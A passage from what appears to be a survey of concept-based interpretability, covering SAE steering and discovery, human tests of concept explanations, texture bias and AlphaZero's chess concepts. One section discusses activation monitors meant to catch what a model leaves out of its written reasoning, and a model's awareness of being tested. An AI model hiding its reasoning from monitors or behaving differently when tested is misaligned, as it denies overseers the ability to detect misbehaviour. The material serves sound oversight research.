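| In words (prompting) | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Centre, with directions from differences between averages | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| One direction from a difference between averages | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Up to 16 SAE latents | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Best-matching cluster from general text | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Random points around the centre | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

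Prompting worked best on every model except the smallest, which often left the concept out when asked to include it. Among the other methods, having a centre mattered a lot. On the smallest model, random points around the centre did better than SAE latents, but on the larger models a centre without the right directions was nearly useless.

This complicates the comparison with SAEs, because Appapogu and colleagues sampled combinations of SAE latents around zero but gave the better methods a centre calculated from examples of the concept. The SAEs may therefore have done worse partly because of how the researchers used the latents. The clusters in the table are also found concepts, since the method learns 9,000 of them from general text and uses labelled examples only to choose one. Each cluster has its own centre. The clusters beat SAE latents on two models but lost on the other two.

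SAEs had one advantage on the largest model. For all four unordered concepts, they produced the most mentions of things that weren't in the researchers' examples. They produced 57 unlisted animals, for example, compared with 35 for the method with a centre and directions from averages. An SAE learns from general text, so its representation of animals needn't be limited to the 30 on the researchers' list.

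For days of the week, a closed curve through the average activation of each day scored 1.93 on Gemma 3 27B, slightly above prompting at 1.87, but it scored below prompting on Llama and Qwen. The curve also did worse when the researchers withheld some of the days. These scores come from one layer per model and an AI judge that doesn't always agree with people. The current method works only for concepts whose values have an order.

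### Acting on concepts and discovering them

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs did worse in all these comparisons for the same reason. The researcher had first specified a concept to detect or steer towards, and there are good ways to do that without an SAE. A probe on the original activation starts with an advantage because a reconstruction can hold no more information than the activation it came from. Prompting works well for steering because developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and including a topic in an answer is an easy instruction to follow.

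Unlike these simpler methods, an SAE can generate concepts. It produces thousands of candidates, which a researcher can search for the ones that predict some outcome. Peng and colleagues describe how Rajiv Movva and others used SAEs this way to study which properties of headlines predict how many readers engage with them, and which properties of Congressional speeches predict the speaker's party. The latents they found in the speeches included ones for criticism of Congress for inaction and references to tax cuts for the wealthy.

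Kantamneni and colleagues report and check two small discoveries of this kind. The first concerned CoLA, a standard dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent appeared to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it contradicted the labels did look ungrammatical, which suggested that some labels were wrong. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement. Both results support the hypothesis, although the estimated share of wrong labels depends on who judges the sentences.

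On the disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the language models more often than a logistic regression trained on the CoLA labels did, as one would hope of a concept learned without the faulty labels. But agreeing with the language models on these sentences means contradicting the label, which random guessing would do half the time. Over all the sentences, the latent was about as accurate as the logistic regression, so it must have done worse where the labels were right.

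The other discovery came from a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A latent that separated the two fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A detector trained on this dataset could score well by learning that difference but fail on texts from other sources.

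In both cases, the researchers later reached the same conclusion without an SAE. The logistic regression also picked out mislabelled CoLA sentences, and the human-or-AI classifier, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs should therefore be compared with strong baselines for discovery as much as for detection. The SAE still had practical advantages, because its latents already had public descriptions and it could separate several patterns that a single classifier would blend together.

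Discovering hypotheses also requires less of an SAE than fully describing the network does. Paulo and Belrose found that latents change with the training seed, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants the network's own list of concepts. But someone looking for hypotheses about headlines can test each candidate on new headlines and discard those that fail. The main drawback of an imperfect SAE is then that it misses some good hypotheses. However, a successful hypothesis about headlines is evidence about readers, and it doesn't show that the language model uses the concept.

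Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, and they see increasingly positive results there, especially when cost is considered. Their distinction still explains why SAEs can look like a failure in some papers and a success in others.

### From complete accounts to monitors

By the end of 2025, the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks with objective scores. One example he gave was Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it was being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

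Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much to popularise SAEs, announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to break networks into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

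This work is urgent partly because developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Monitors that read internal activations could catch what the text leaves out. Such a monitor doesn't need a full list of the model's concepts, but it must catch what reading the output or running a simple linear probe would miss. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language have proved easier to develop than complete explanations. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

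## What people can recognise, predict and learn from network concepts

An explanation has to make sense to somebody, unlike a monitor, which can work even if nobody understands the concepts behind it. Researchers test this by asking people whether a concept's examples have something in common, whether an explanation helps them predict a network's output, or whether they can learn something new from a network. People do well on many of the recognition tests, but concepts they recognise easily don't always help them predict what a network will do.

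### Recognising what a concept's examples share

People usually see a theme in automatically found concepts, but they may name it differently. When Ghorbani and colleagues had 30 people describe ACE's concepts in one word, 77% of the descriptions used one of the two most common words for the concept. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both names fit the pictures, but they lead to different predictions about the network. If the concept is "face", the network should not detect it in a photograph that shows only someone's legs.

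Fel and colleagues set a harder test for CRAFT. They showed people five crops from images of one class, four from one concept and one from another, and asked them to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 36 machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time, and the 37 laypeople 61%. After CRAFT split the concepts into sub-concepts, the scores were 75% and 67%, although the experts' improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

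The theme people see can also be the wrong one. Yeh and colleagues made images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the correct labels. Several methods each extracted five concepts from a network trained on these images. For each method, eight of the 20 participants looked at ten examples of each concept and picked the shape the examples had in common.

| Method | Answers matching the most popular answer (of 5) | Correct shapes found (of 5) |
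|---|---|---|
| ACE, using image patches | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| ACE, using image segments | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| K-means clustering | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Principal components | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 |

All eight people who judged the patch version of ACE found exactly three of the five shapes. They nearly always agreed with one another, so they missed the other two because of poor concepts, not carelessness. On real photographs, where nobody knows the right answer, the same agreement would have looked like success.

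The concepts in a good set should also be easy to tell apart. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a matching test in which each of 41 participants saw photographs with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. The test compared ACE with MCD, which represents a concept by several directions instead of one, and with a new method, HU-MCD. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same design with 58 people and their own new method.

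| Study and method | Regions matched correctly | Concepts called recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: HU-MCD | 70% | 67% |
| 2025: ACE | 43% | 46% |
| 2025: MCD | 31% | 50% |
| 2026: ConEx | 72% | 70% |
| 2026: ACE | 58% | 50% |
| 2026: MCD | 34% | 62% |

In both studies, people called MCD's concepts recognisable more often than ACE's but were worse at matching them. MCD's concepts for a class looked much alike, so each made sense on its own but was hard to tell from the others. The two studies used different classes and participants, and ACE's matching score rose by 15 percentage points from one to the other, so scores from separate studies are not comparable.

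The new methods produce clear concepts partly because they use tools that already divide images as people do. HU-MCD cuts each image into objects and parts with SAM, a segmentation model trained on outlines that people annotated. ConEx uses another segmentation model to find attributes listed by GPT-4o. The pieces are therefore likely to be recognisable even if the network divides images differently. Both papers also tested how removing and restoring concepts changed the network's predictions, and the new methods generally did better than ACE and MCD on those tests too. These results are better evidence about the network than the matching scores are.

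### Whether larger vision models are easier to read

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger networks, which have more room to give each concept its own unit, have clearer units. They compared nine image classifiers, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images, and others had first trained on 400 million.

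Over 1,900 participants took part in a test of 767 units. For each unit, they saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time for all the models, compared with 50% for guessing. They did slightly worse on the most recent designs than on GoogLeNet, and models whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to interpret.

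Even this 80% depended on an easy test, in which the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used images with slightly less extreme activations in two of the models, accuracy fell sharply. Participants had learned to recognise a unit's strongest examples, but not how it behaves on more ordinary images. Units that fired rarely were no easier to understand than others.

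Later studies found large improvements from changing the unit or the network's design. In a study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, 38 volunteers looked at ten images that activated each unit, then rated how interpretable the unit was from 1 to 5. They rated SAE latents far higher than the network's own channels. Cammarata's 2026 retraining of InceptionV1 made nearly all the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without making the network larger. Neither study used the two-image test, so we can't compare the size of these improvements with the earlier results.

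Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested whether heat maps made concepts clearer. One group saw a concept's images with heat maps and another without. Heat maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and the rating of a concept for upward-facing curves by 2.5 points. However, this comparison covered only concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without heat maps. Some of those ratings would have been low by chance, so a second group would probably have rated the same concepts higher even without heat maps.

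### Predicting the model's answer

People may misjudge how well they understand a network, so their own ratings can't show whether they do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) instead measured whether explanations helped people predict a classifier's answers. The study recruited 1,150 people and tested six kinds of heat map. Fel and colleagues later used the same design to test concepts.

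Participants had to learn the classifier's rule from examples. They saw five images with its answers and, depending on their group, an explanation of each answer. Then they predicted its answers for seven new images without any explanations. They did this three times. One comparison group saw no explanations, and another saw heat maps that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any added picture made people pay more attention. The usefulness of an explanation is

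$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after learning with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after learning without them}}$$

There were three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves mostly by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, a standard classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Half of the classifier's answers in each animal task were wrong, so recognising the animal was not enough to predict the classifier's answer.

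| What participants saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated heat maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency heat maps | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Grad-CAM heat maps | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE concepts | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT concepts with heat maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

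The utilities given here are averages over the three rounds. CRAFT's concepts were very helpful for detecting the reliance on backgrounds, with a utility of 1.53. On the leaves, their utility was 1.15, only slightly better than that of the best heat maps. On the foxes it was 0.87, so people predicted the classifier less accurately with CRAFT's explanations than without any, and about as accurately as by chance. ACE did worse still, at 0.78.

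Fel and colleagues also compared their concept groups with figures from Colin and colleagues' earlier experiment, so differences between the two sets of participants may have affected the results. Such differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for huskies and wolves, but they could explain a gap of one or two percentage points on the leaves.

Concept explanations have also failed to help people on data with a known answer. Colin and colleagues describe a study in which people had to identify the features that biased a model trained on artificial images. Those shown concept explanations or altered versions of the images did no better than those shown no explanation.

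### Why clear concepts may not help

When people rate a concept's clarity, they judge how well its examples fit together. Replacing every concept's stated importance with a random number would not change these ratings, but it would make the explanation useless for prediction.

A clear and important concept can also fail to distinguish between the likely answers. For example, goldfinches and yellow warblers both have a "yellow belly". Better photographs of yellow bellies would raise the concept's rating but would not help tell the two birds apart.

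Colin and colleagues found evidence of this problem with heat maps when they measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes of each task. Heat maps were less useful when these regions looked more alike. On the foxes, the regions were very similar for every method. They suggested that heat maps failed because they show where a classifier looks but not what it detects there. CRAFT was designed to show both, yet it didn't help on the foxes either. Perhaps a group of examples that people would call "ears" is too broad when the classifier's answer depends on a small difference in their shape.

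Familiar concepts may even mislead people. Ghorbani and colleagues describe an experiment by Been Kim and others in which people confidently found support for contradictory conclusions in identical heat maps. Similarly, a participant who recognises a fox's ears may assume that the classifier uses them as a person would, but that assumption is a poor guide when half of the classifier's answers are wrong. This could explain why the groups shown concepts did worse than people who saw no explanations, though the fox experiment did not test it.

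Long explanations are another obstacle, as most participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study did not want to read more than 32 concepts. Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between detail and understanding. A list of all the network's parameters would be completely faithful but impossible to use, while a simple rule may be easy to use but wrong. Automated faithfulness scores don't identify the best balance. In the two tasks where heat maps helped people, some of the least useful maps had some of the best faithfulness scores.

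### Whether human agreement is a fair standard

The case for judging concepts by human agreement is that explanations are for people. A concept that a doctor can't understand doesn't help the doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis, however accurately it describes the network. Only tests with people can measure whether people understand a concept. Requiring agreement also guards against one researcher reading a personal interpretation into an ambiguous set of pictures.

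Judging concepts by whether people agree on them favours familiar concepts, because people agree on those most easily. A method that reports "wheel" and "window" will score better than one that reports an unfamiliar pattern, even if the network relies on the unfamiliar pattern. Colin and colleagues make a similar objection to scoring heat maps against regions that people have marked as important. Scoring this way means assuming that the classifier uses the same features as people, and the scores have not predicted whether heat maps help people make decisions.

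Similarity to people is not a good measure of a network's ability either. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, compared ten models with brain scans of 16 people who had read 180 words, each shown with pictures or in sentences. The researchers calculated how different every pair of concepts was in each model and in the scans, then measured how well each model's differences matched those in the scans. Two older vision-language models, VisualBERT and LXMERT, matched the scans better than newer generative models that are better at practical tasks.

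Human agreement is a fair test of whether an explanation communicates something, but weak evidence that the network uses the concept. Prediction tests measure understanding better than ratings do, because they penalise explanations that seem clear but mislead people about the network.

### Texture and shape in image classifiers

In a well-known case, people and image classifiers relied on different features. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested both on pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People named the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the period, did so about 22% of the time and otherwise named the texture. "Cat outline" would therefore be a better concept than "elephant skin" if judged by agreement with people, even though the texture had more influence on the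 network's answer.

Ghorbani and colleagues found evidence for the same conclusion using collages that scattered a class's important concepts and so destroyed the shape of the whole object. For more than half of the 100 classes, the network still classified over 40% of the collages correctly.

The difference is smaller in some later networks. In 2023, a Google vision transformer with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time when shape and texture conflicted, as with the cat and elephant. The original conclusion is also in dispute. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues (2025) weakened shape, texture and colour separately instead of putting them in conflict. They found that the older kind of network relied mainly on local shape, the small details of form rather than the outline of the whole object. The collage results fit this explanation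 too, because a scattered piece of an animal keeps both its local shapes and its texture. Under either explanation, a study that accepted only whole-object shapes as good concepts would have missed much of what these networks used.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

If a network's unfamiliar concepts are useful, people may be able to learn them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues first looked for concepts that people already had, such as material balance and king safety. Many of these came from the hand-written formula of the chess program Stockfish. They trained linear probes to read each concept from AlphaZero's activations at different layers and points in training.

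As AlphaZero trained, many human concepts became readable by probes. So the network had learned to encode ideas that people developed over centuries, without being given them. Like other probe results, this doesn't show that AlphaZero used the concepts to choose its moves.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that people did not have. The procedure had four parts:

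1. **Extraction.** AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that scored higher on the continuations it preferred than on those it rejected. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
2. **Novelty.** They compared the activations from AlphaZero's own games with those from human games. They kept a candidate only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games could rebuild its direction better than the patterns in human games could.
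3. **Teachability.** They trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated the candidate. They kept the candidate if this student then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions.
4. **Human learning.** Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions for the same concepts.

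All four grandmasters solved more of the positions after studying AlphaZero's play. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn. The teachability filter matters because a person is unlikely to learn a concept from a handful of examples if another network can't learn it from examples. However, the study provides little evidence about the concepts that failed the filter, and AlphaZero may rely heavily on some of them.

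The evidence for human learning is limited. If each of the four grandmasters had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16 (about 6%), slightly above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Practice alone makes getting better more likely than getting worse, and the later positions may have been easier. The study had no control group, which could have studied equally difficult positions that did not illustrate the new concepts.

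If the grandmasters did improve, the new positions make it less likely that they had only memorised particular moves. But they may have learned a general habit, such as considering quieter or stranger moves, rather than the specific concepts the researchers extracted. Their improvement also would not show that AlphaZero uses those concept directions in its computation.

### New words for machine concepts

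The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without a name for any of the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for such concepts. They argue that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, so an existing word will often describe a machine's concept badly. A new word would let people refer to the concept without the meaning of an old one. It should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information.

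In their demonstration, the researchers teach new words to a language model. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add an embedding for the new word and train only those numbers, using examples of the answers they want, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Users can then put the word in an ordinary request. The researchers used one new word to control the length of the model's answers and another to make repeated answers to the same request more varied.

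These examples show that a model can learn a new word without any change to its other parameters. But people already had the concepts of length and variety, so the examples are better evidence that people can teach concepts to machines than the reverse. A new word could also give a false sense of understanding, just as a neat label for an SAE latent can. A stronger test would give one group of people a word for an unfamiliar machine concept and examples of its use, and give another group only the examples. If the word helps, the first group should better predict what the model will do in new cases.
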